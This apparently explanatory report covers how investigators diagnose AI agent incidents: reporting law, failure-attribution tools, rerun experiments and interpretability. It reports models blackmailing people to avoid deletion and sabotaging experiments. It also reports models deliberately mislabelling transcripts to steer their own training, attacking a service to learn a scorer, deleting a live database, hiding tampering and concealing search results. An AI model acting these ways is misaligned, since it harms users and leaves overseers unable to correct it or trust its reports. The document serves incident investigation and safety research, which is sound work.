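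Routine deletion can destroy the evidence before anyone looks for it. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. These policies protect users' privacy, but they suit harm that is obvious within minutes, such as a deleted database, better than a slow leak of guests' details that might take more than a month to discover. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a fixed period, and for longer when an investigation begins or when an agent handles something risky such as payments.

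### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models cover them. What the Act requires after an incident depends on which set of rules applies.

For systems, Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which includes amendments made in July 2026. "High-risk" covers uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products. "Serious" means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it may not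 alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt its package store, which shows why such a rule is useful, although Article 73 probably wouldn't have covered a test inside the company.

These duties have not started. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The page still lists the Commission's guidance on Article 73 as a draft, though the Act required it by August 2025.

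*Article 55* of the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the details. Following the Code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that doesn't follow it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

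The Code asks for a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. The analysis can come after the first report. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code doesn't specify a method for the analysis, a gap Ezell and colleagues noticed in an earlier draft.

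California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues describe its reporting deadlines and its definition of a "critical safety incident", but they don't mention any requirement to analyze root causes or keep transcripts. New York's RAISE Act has adopted SB 53's definition.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Root cause analysis | Keeping transcripts |
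|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | An investigation, with a risk assessment and corrective action | Not mentioned; the Act separately requires high-risk systems to record logs |
| Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk that sign it | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes | Not by name; signatories keep the relevant information they gather for at least five years |
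| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None described | None described |

The Code's five-year retention rule applies to transcripts that a company has already collected for an incident, so it doesn't help if the company deleted them on schedule before anyone noticed the harm.

The Code's deadlines also run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, not from the day of the harm. If the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's five days to report it would have begun around 20 July, a week after the break-in, when its investigators found the stolen credentials. A company that is slow to trace an attack to its own agents gets more time to report it, so it has little reason to look quickly. This is hard to avoid, since a company can't report a connection it hasn't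 found.

SB 53 poses a different difficulty because part of its definition of a reportable incident depends on the model's conduct. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophe, but one clause covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The clause applies only if this behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A model that deletes monitoring code because it is confused would probably not meet the clause, but one that deletes it to escape monitoring might. The developer therefore has to diagnose the incident before it knows whether it must report it, and it probably avoids reporting if it concludes that the model was confused.

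Few of the incidents described so far would clearly have required a report. The PocketOS deletion involved a coding agent, which is unlikely to be a high-risk system, and the company recovered its data within days. The hotel's cancelled bookings would fall outside all three rules. Insurers might still ask for a report in some of these cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and a business may well claim for a lost database even when no law requires it to report the loss.

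Sidhu and colleagues identify further gaps. The AI Act's definition leaves out near misses, and AI has no widely used system for collecting them. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would be a near miss if the company could undo it in time. Regulators also haven't settled whether a report should contain enough information to explain an incident or only enough to show that it needs investigating. The Commission's template includes a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't specify whether that is when the harm stopped or when the company fixed the system.

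Responsibility for the records is just as unclear, because the signs of an incident may be spread among the developer, the cloud provider and the customer. Automatic monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that some agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace what happened. They propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, which would help if companies adopted them.

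### The decisive step

Even complete records may be too long for people to read, which is why METR had AI models read most of OpenAI's transcripts. Researchers have built more specialised software that looks for the decisive step, the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. Call the failed run τ, and let τ[t] be the same run with the action at step t corrected and the later steps following from it. The decisive step is then:

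t* = min { t : τ fails and τ[t] succeeds }

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a similar formula, taking the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. In practice, people often choose the step by reading the transcript and judging what a correction would have done, without rerunning anything.

The formula identifies a step only if correcting that step alone would have prevented the failure. Suppose an agent books a trip for the wrong date and to the wrong airport, and either error alone would ruin it. Correcting one still leaves the other, so the formula identifies no step. If the trip fails only because the two errors combine, the formula picks the earlier one, although correcting the later one would have worked just as well. Cook's objection to a single root cause therefore also applies to the steps of one run.

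Errors can combine to cause a failure. *VERSE* (2026), which tests diagnoses by replaying runs, describes an experiment that inserted faults into 297 successful runs and replayed them. Across 3,868 trials, one fault made the run fail 35.7% of the time, while two faults together did so 81.0% of the time. Finding an error in a transcript therefore doesn't show that it mattered, since most single faults in this experiment did not make the run fail.

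### Who&When and AgentRx

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, was an early way to measure how well software finds the decisive step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 failed runs by groups of agents working together. Experts discussed each run over several rounds until they agreed which agent was responsible and at which step. The benchmark came with three ways to ask a language model for the answer: the model can read the whole transcript at once, judge it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half contains the error.

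Researchers score these methods on whether they identify the right agent and the right step. Identifying the agent is easier because a method can choose the wrong step and still get the agent right, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. In an incident with a single agent, like the one at PocketOS, only the step needs to be identified.

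AgentRx gives the model more help. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced it along with 115 failed runs that people had annotated by hand. The software converts the transcript to a standard format, then writes rules that the run should obey, based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and what has happened so far. Each rule specifies when it applies. For example, when an agent looks up a product and tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx writes a rule that recounts the options in the tool's reply. The software checks every step against the rules that apply and lists the violations with their evidence. A language model then reads the transcript and the list, picks the step from which the run never recovered, and assigns the failure to one of nine categories.

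The first release of *AgentRx* reported that its method improved accuracy at finding the step by 23.6 percentage points over simpler prompting. The current version (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has 170 annotated runs and compares the method with the same judge without the extra help.

| Type of run | Median length | Judge alone finds the step | AgentRx finds the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
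| Cloud service incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Across all runs, AgentRx finds the right step about 56% of the time. Its best result comes from runs of about three steps, where a random guess would be right roughly a third of the time. On the web and file tasks, it is wrong in nearly two runs out of three, and its answer is on average about 14 steps from the right one.

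Barke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 75% over prior work. This is a relative improvement over a version of the Who&When method, adapted to their definition, that found the step in only 18.8% of the retail runs. The gains over the judge alone, of about 2 to 13 percentage points, are a better measure of what the rules and categories add. They may still slightly overstate the benefit, because the table gives the best of several variants for each type of run. For the cloud incidents, the best variant used a checklist of failure categories but not the list of violations.

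AgentRx can still save an investigator time. Annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes to diagnose each run, and a cheaper version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents a run. AgentRx also shows its evidence, so a person can check whether the T-shirt count was wrong.

That evidence can also draw attention to the wrong event. In one run, an agent based its plan on the false belief that it had downloaded a PDF. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run. AgentRx identified the filter as the root cause, but the block was a consequence of the earlier error. In another run, a query failed because of a fault in the service it was calling, but the judge looked for the fault in the query because most of the rules concerned how the agent had written it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out faults in the environment and in the scoring before blaming the agent. It recommends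 leaving the cause unresolved and naming the missing observation if the transcript doesn't isolate a single origin.

### Tests that give away the answer

People can disagree about which error caused a failure. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which experts marked one error as the cause, but the agent recovered from it by switching tools and failed because of a later error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses such ambiguity with a benchmark of 289 runs that accepts more than one expert view of what went wrong.

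Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, is meant to avoid the dispute by using deliberately inserted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's builders inserted an error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

However, inserting an error into a run can leave traces unrelated to the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record their reasoning. A simple classifier that saw only one step's reasoning at a time picked the faulty step in 95 to 100% of cases. In one system, the record contained no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the runs as an investigator would, was right in 58.8%. A tool could therefore score almost perfectly by learning to spot the insertion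 and still be of little use in a real incident.

*VERSE* also relies on inserted faults, and finds that software reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than its location. But in the 45% of cases where the software's confidence was above 85%, it was right 95% of the time. If that holds for real incidents, an investigator could accept the confident diagnoses provisionally and spend most of their time on the others.

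### When nothing in the run looks wrong

All these tools start from a failed task, and the formula can't identify a decisive step without one. The OpenAI agent that copied a software library during training earned a reward, so its run counts as a success by the scorer's standard and has no decisive step. The same is true of any run in which Alibaba's agent mined cryptocurrency and still passed its tests.

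An investigator can partly fix this by treating the harm as the failure. At PocketOS, the decisive step would then be the earliest one whose correction would have saved the database, perhaps when the agent took the token from the unrelated file. The investigator would know which part of the reasoning to read first, but not why the agent took the token.

AgentRx's categories don't supply the reason either. The one called "Intent–Plan Misalignment" means that the agent misread the user's goal, which is a mistake rather than a deliberate violation. An agent that overlooked a ban and one that knowingly ignored it would both belong under failure to follow instructions. The rules are more promising, because software can check them in successful runs too. One of Microsoft's examples is a rule against deleting data without the user's confirmation, which the PocketOS agent would have broken whatever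 its reasons. But such a check finds only violations of rules that a person or the software has already written.

An agent pursuing an unwanted goal may break no rule and make no visible error. Suppose the hotel's agent cancels the right bookings, then offers the empty rooms to one travel agency before any other. The manager has allowed it to resell rooms, and the rooms sell, so software that reads one run at a time would find nothing to report. An investigator who compared several hundred runs might notice the pattern, but would still have to find out whether the agent favours that agency or just contacts the first name on its list.

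## Rerunning the incident: experiments that separate intent from error

The hotel's investigator could test why the agent offers empty rooms to one travel agency first. If the agent starts at the top of its list, shuffling the list will end the preference. The cause could also be a sentence in the contact file that calls this agency "our longest-standing partner". The investigator runs the job 20 times with that sentence and 20 times with a neutral one of the same length, shuffling the list of five agencies each time. The agency gets the first offer in 14 runs with the original sentence and in 6 with the neutral one.

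An agent choosing at random would pick this agency about 4 times in 20, so 6 is unremarkable. The sentence seems to matter, but 40 runs are too few to tell how much. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85% with the sentence and from 15 to 52% without it. These ranges overlap slightly, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 40 such experiments. The best estimate of the effect is 40 percentage points, though anything from about 9 to 62 would fit the data. To measure it to within 10 points, the investigator would need about 160 runs of each version.

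*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same kind of range for models doing simulated office work, also with 20 runs per model. The paper treats 20 runs as enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank models by how often it occurs.

Testing many possible causes makes false alarms likely. If an investigator tests ten harmless sentences and accepts any result that chance would produce less than once in 20 tries, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly appear to be a cause. The most striking result is also likely to shrink in a repeat test because luck helped it stand out, an effect called regression to the mean. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measures how twelve features of a model's environment affect its behaviour, took specific steps to avoid this. An investigator can avoid it by testing the leading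 candidate again with new runs and ignoring the runs that first drew attention to it.

### Model forensics in two steps

From the experiment, the hotel learns which sentence to delete, but not whether the agent knew that the manager wouldn't want the favouritism. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda study this harder question, which they call model forensics, in *Model Incrimination* (2026). They practise on six simulated jobs in which models do something worrying. They first read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then change the prompt or the environment to test them. Because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, they rely on agreement between independent experiments.

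*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one of these investigations. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, had to install a program that checks code for a certain kind of error before every commit (a saved change to the project). It then had to commit a small file. The project already contained many such errors, so the new program blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions and commit the file with a workaround. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

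Kimi often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested that it used workarounds out of laziness. If so, workarounds should become rarer as the number of errors falls, and their rate did fall smoothly. The researchers also tested whether Kimi had misunderstood the job and thought it should leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes have advised leaving them alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. These two results make a good case for laziness, because a misunderstanding would explain neither.

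The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would catch the workaround, so an agent trying to hide it should choose a narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work, but the researchers never saw this happen.

They treat this result as weak evidence of innocence. Kimi may have suspected a test, or it may not have realised that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have known that the user would disapprove and been unwilling to hide what it had done. That last case would still be misalignment, which doesn't require concealment. Kimi sometimes reasoned that its approach was "more proper than the user's", so in those runs it seems to have known that the user had asked for something else.

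The investigators could check the test by telling Kimi to hide its workaround. If Kimi still didn't choose the narrow review, the test could not have detected concealment.

### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

The same four researchers studied a later model, Kimi K2.5, in a simulation where the user asked it only to make a fundraising email to investors more compelling. A legal review in the company's files revealed that the biggest client was a government security agency in Myanmar that used the company's product to watch ethnic minorities. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance to the investors in 65% of runs.

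Its reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the lack of supervision. The researchers changed these details one at a time, then several together.

| Change | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Nothing worrying in the legal review | 0% |
| Ethical content removed, so that the client watches vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the job runs unsupervised | 51% |
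| A statement that investors face no risk | 54% |
| A legal assessment that calls the work lawful | 56% |
| Client in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single factor, but Kimi K2.5 still disclosed in about a third of runs without it. Disclosure nearly stopped only when the researchers removed several reasons at once.

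The country shows why testing factors singly can mislead. Moving the client to Sweden lowered the rate by only 6 points in the original files, a difference that could easily be chance. But after the researchers had removed most of the other reasons, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. Suppose the country alone would lead Kimi K2.5 to disclose with probability *a*, and all the other reasons together would do so with probability *b*. If the two act independently, then:

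P(disclosure) = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Let *a* be 15.5%. When the other reasons produce disclosure in 59% of runs, adding the country raises the rate to 65%. When they produce it in only 3%, adding the country raises it to 18%, close to the measured 19%. The country could therefore have been equally influential in both settings and still have raised the rate less in the first, because Kimi K2.5 usually had another reason to disclose there.

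The formula doesn't fit all the data. In an intermediate version, where the files still suggested that the company had misled investors about the client, moving the client to Sweden lowered the rate by 5 points, from 18% to 13%. The formula predicts a fall of about 13 points, so the reasons must overlap in some way. An investigator could find such hidden factors by adding the reasons back one at a time, as with the lines in Grok's prompt.

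Changing the email's recipient complicated the ethical explanation. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board but in only 11% when writing to landlords. If it mainly wanted to stop the surveillance, it should have readily told a reporter or a regulator, but it did so in only 29% and 23% of runs, respectively. The researchers concluded that it was mostly protecting people who were about to make a financial decision without the facts. The ethical content probably mattered because it made those facts worse.

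### What models write about their own motives

The researchers also made Kimi K2.5 justify each change to the email. When it disclosed the surveillance, it cited investor protection in 100% of its justifications, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. But in the experiments, ethical content mattered about three times as much as either investor protection or legal compliance, so someone who relied on the justifications would have picked the wrong main motive. When the researchers made the model rank its motives instead, it most often put human rights first, so its answer depended on how they asked.

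A model's judgment of an action can also depend on whether the question presents the action as its own. In another simulation, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked about it as a continuation of the model's own run, but never when they described the same action in the third person. A model can also accept too much guilt, as the PocketOS agent did in its confession, so an investigator should ask both ways and treat any disagreement between the answers as a warning.

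Investigators can also test the chain of thought by experiment. In one simulation, DeepSeek's model R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had secretly made a test too easy so that models would not be used in autonomous weapons. Asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer. R1 often reasoned that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should act consistently with it. When the researchers repeatedly regenerated R1's reasoning to keep out sentences about the earlier copy, the rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Those sentences therefore had some influence, but most of the deception continued without them.

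Training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving that behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

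An investigator who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning could have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number mentioned would have fallen by about 10% (1.26 × 63.6/88.8 ≈ 0.90). Before relying on an agent's reasoning, an investigator should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised it.

### An innocent explanation or only a trigger?

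Experiments like these have made several alarming results look less sinister. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Hopman and colleagues' study of simulations in which models blackmailed people to avoid deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to analyse what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% when the researchers removed that instruction.

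In another case, Gemini 3 Pro had explicit instructions to use only one tool, but it used others when that tool became corrupted. It stopped once the prompt explained what to do if the tool didn't work. In a third, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help an older model solve mathematics problems, and it often copied in the answers to the problems used to check its progress. It stopped when the harness made it note after every turn whether it risked copying in answers.

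The essay presents all three explanations as benign. This is most convincing for Gemini, because the original instructions didn't cover the situation it faced. The blackmail experiment identifies a trigger, an instruction to think about its goals, but doesn't show that the model's behavior was benign. Opus 4.1 still resorted to blackmail in nearly a fifth of runs without that instruction, and telling a model to think about its goals is very different from asking it to blackmail someone. A company can delete the sentence from its own prompts, but a customer may write something similar. Other research cited in the essay found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail. This is evidence against one sinister explanation, but it doesn't establish that the cause was innocent.

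The Kimi case is ambiguous in a different way. The researchers think the notes corrected poor judgement, but they could also have deterred deliberate cheating, because a request to write about the risk of cheating suggests that somebody is checking for it. It would help to know whether the copying also stopped when Kimi had reason to believe nobody would read the notes.

Researchers should apply the same caution to alarming explanations. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies attributing human-like misalignment to models need stronger evidence before people can base critical safety decisions on them.

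Reversing what the agent stands to achieve can separate a motive from a trigger better than removing a sentence from the prompt, which often can't distinguish them. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude models transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The Claude models had to label whether the other model had complied, and the right answer was always no. In one version, they were told that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers. When developers would instead train against transcripts labelled "compliant", it was wrong in only 3.3%.

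Opus 4.8's errors depended on which label would protect the behaviour it approved of. Misreading the question should have produced about as many errors in both versions, because the transcripts and the question were the same. The difference is strong evidence of intent, and the same motive appeared in some models' reasoning. The version with no stated consequence also gives a rough estimate of ordinary error. In that version, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong in 27.8% of its answers, often because it counted an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher rule. When the refusing behaviour was threatened, it was wrong in 85.6%, about 58 points more than ordinary misreading can explain.

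### A test for reward-seeking

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how a scorer worked, which raises the question of how much training had taught them to care about scorers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test for reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one.

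The test therefore puts the grader's preferences in conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learns the reverse. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. Both copies then do the same job.

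It isn't enough to change the model's belief about the grader alone. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may assume that users like it too and adopt it to please them. Giving the grader and the developer opposite preferences removes this ambiguity. For a behaviour *f*, such as breaking a promise to finish a task, the researchers calculate:

gap = logit R(grader wants *f*, developer doesn't) − logit R(developer wants *f*, grader doesn't)

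R is the share of runs in which the model does *f*, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). The logit scale keeps a strong preference from looking weak when the rate is already close to 0 or 100% and has little room to move. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Measured in log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In some runs, the late version mentioned the conflict in its written reasoning and broke the promise anyway, so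 those breaches are unlikely to be mistakes.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the test on models with known loyalties, each trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They argue that this model had learned its loyalty poorly, which is plausible, but the test could equally be at fault. A model that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on programming tests provided a better check. On one set of tasks, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

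OpenAI could use the test to check its claim that training had made its agents more willing to cheat, by comparing versions saved before and after that training. Outside investigators usually couldn't run it, because they can't retrain a commercial model. Even at OpenAI, the result would describe a general tendency and wouldn't prove why one agent acted as it did on 11 July. A finding of no reward-seeking would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and a model may recall the invented facts when questioned but fail to use them during a complicated task.

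### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Reruns can also show whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into a systematic part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance

incoherence = Variance / Error

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times on models available in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models made fewer errors, but on the hardest questions their remaining errors were no more consistent and sometimes less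 so.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The attack on Hugging Face is an exception, since hundreds of agents worked for days toward much the same goal. However, the messages they exchanged probably made them more alike.

For an investigator, the split is useful but doesn't separate intent from error. Suppose an ambiguous name leads an agent to delete the wrong table in every rerun. Its error is completely systematic, but it is still a mistake. The opposite can happen too. Take an action that either occurs or doesn't, count each occurrence as an error of 1, and let *p* be the share of runs in which it occurs. Then:

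Bias² = *p*², Variance = *p*(1 − *p*), Error = *p*, incoherence = 1 − *p*

Kimi K2 Thinking's workaround occurred in 13% of runs, so its incoherence on this measure would be 87%. That would make it look almost like random failure, even though the experiments traced it to a consistent preference for less work. When there are only two possible outcomes, the measure restates how often the action occurs. It is more informative when an agent can fail in many ways. For example, ten reruns that all damage the same file suggest a common cause. If each rerun damages a different file, confusion is more likely.

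Hägele and colleagues point out that their method also requires a clearly defined right answer, as in a multiple-choice question. An agent's task, such as tidying up a database, may not have one.

### When the rerun differs from the incident

An agent may behave differently if it suspects that the rerun is a test. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. There was little sign that suspicion mattered, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a large effect.

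A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research on Gemini models that recognised they were being tested for a particular misdeed and then committed it on purpose. The study of Kimi K2.5 excluded the runs in which the model mentioned a possible test, which were under 10% of the total. That was sensible, but it can't remove suspicion that the model never wrote down. After a real incident, investigators can start the agent from the original files and messages, which are likely to be more convincing than an invented company.

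Even if the company kept all the necessary records, the rerun may still differ from the incident because an outside website or service has changed since then. The essay suggests having a language model imitate the missing service, but a clumsy imitation could make the agent suspicious.

Randomness also limits what reruns can show. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental obstacle to reconstructing an incident. Reruns show how often an agent would do something in a given situation, but not what led to it on one occasion. A small number of reruns may also miss a rare action.

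The investigator can improve the odds of reproducing the damage by starting partway through the job. They keep the original transcript up to a chosen step and let the agent continue from there many times. Suppose the agent deletes a live database in 2% of continuations from step 40 but in 80% from step 60. Something between those steps made the deletion likely, and the investigator can find it by repeatedly halving the range. This works even if no step in between looks like an error.

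*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) avoids the randomness of new runs by keeping the model's response fixed, changing the prompt, and measuring how the next-word probabilities change at each point in the response. In the hotel's case, an investigator could check which words in the agent's original reasoning about the travel agency become much less likely when the sentence about the longest-standing partner is removed from the prompt. This would show where in the reasoning the sentence had its effect, which counting the offers can't do. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it would miss any other reasoning that could have led the agent to the same choice.

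## Looking inside the model: what interpretability adds to a diagnosis

Reruns show how an agent's behaviour changes when investigators change what it reads. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, also lets them examine and alter what happens between reading and acting. This is most useful when a transcript contains no reasoning, or reasoning that may not match what led to the damage. Usually only the developer can do this for a commercial model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on tests of the new model, was the company's first system card to use these methods.

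### From a list of numbers to evidence

As a model reads or writes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An investigator first looks for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. One method is to give the model pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, such as descriptions of a live database and of a test copy, and subtract the average activations for one kind of text from the average for the other. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into patterns called features, using a large dictionary of them but only a few at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

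The investigator then checks whether the pattern was active at the harmful step. In its confession, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged to staging. If the pattern for "test copy" was strongly active as the agent wrote the deletion command, that would support the confession. But it would only be a correlation, because the word "staging" elsewhere in the transcript could activate the pattern even if the pattern had no effect on the command.

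To test for an effect, the investigator reruns the job from just before the harmful step and changes the activations directly, which researchers call steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activations, v is the pattern and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative one suppresses it. If suppressing "test copy" makes the agent delete the volume much less often, its belief that the volume was a test copy probably helped cause the deletion, and a mistake becomes the better explanation.

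Any large change to the activations can disturb a model, so the investigator also needs to suppress random patterns for comparison. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 60% of ordinary reruns, 20% of those with "test copy" suppressed and 50% of those with random patterns suppressed. The investigator can then credit only 30 points of the 40-point drop to the concept. Anthropic used this control when it suppressed Claude Opus 4.5's internal signs of knowing that it was being tested. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly in automated audits, but suppressing random features had a similar, though weaker, effect.

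Feature labels also need caution. The autoencoder for Opus 4.5 had about three million features, so an investigator who searches long enough will probably find one with an alarming name at almost any step. When Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it chose most of its concepts in advance and flagged a transcript only if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. This last step was necessary because, with 50 unrelated features and a 1% threshold, at least one feature would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

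### Claude Opus 4.5 and the planted news

The false search summary by Claude Opus 4.5 shows what activations can add when a transcript gives no reason for an action. An automated auditor was testing an early version of the model and invented web search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model had been told that the user would not see the raw results. It ignored the results and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in interpretability, based on what it already knew.

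The published transcript shows no reasoning between the search results and the summary. The model might have been protecting Anthropic's reputation or failed to use the results. It might also have taken them for a prompt injection, as Anthropic concluded.

According to Anthropic, a feature linked to prompt injections activated on the planted results, and one for "ignoring prompt injections" activated before the model answered. This is good evidence that the model processed the results and treated them as suspect. Anthropic found the same pattern in other training transcripts, including one where the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. That instruction had nothing to do with Anthropic's reputation, so the model didn't need to be loyal to Anthropic to behave this way.

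Loyalty could still have made the model quicker to distrust this news. To check, an investigator could plant equally damaging news about another company and see whether the model passed it on. Anthropic also reports no steering test for this case. If suppressing the injection feature had made the model pass on the news, that would have been causal evidence for the explanation, which currently rests on a correlation.

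The features also complicated the innocent explanation. One for "holding back one's true thoughts" was active, and another for "fake explanations" activated as the answer continued. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its silence as a form of concealment, and called this undesirable even though the training had mostly worked as intended. The diagnosis is therefore that the model correctly identified the text as planted but misled the user about what the search had returned.

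It is harder to establish whether the model intended to mislead. In the same system card, Anthropic describes a feature for fraud or deception that became active when the model played a customer in harmless call-centre training. Features are named after the texts that activate them most strongly, and a model may use the same feature for pretending and for lying.

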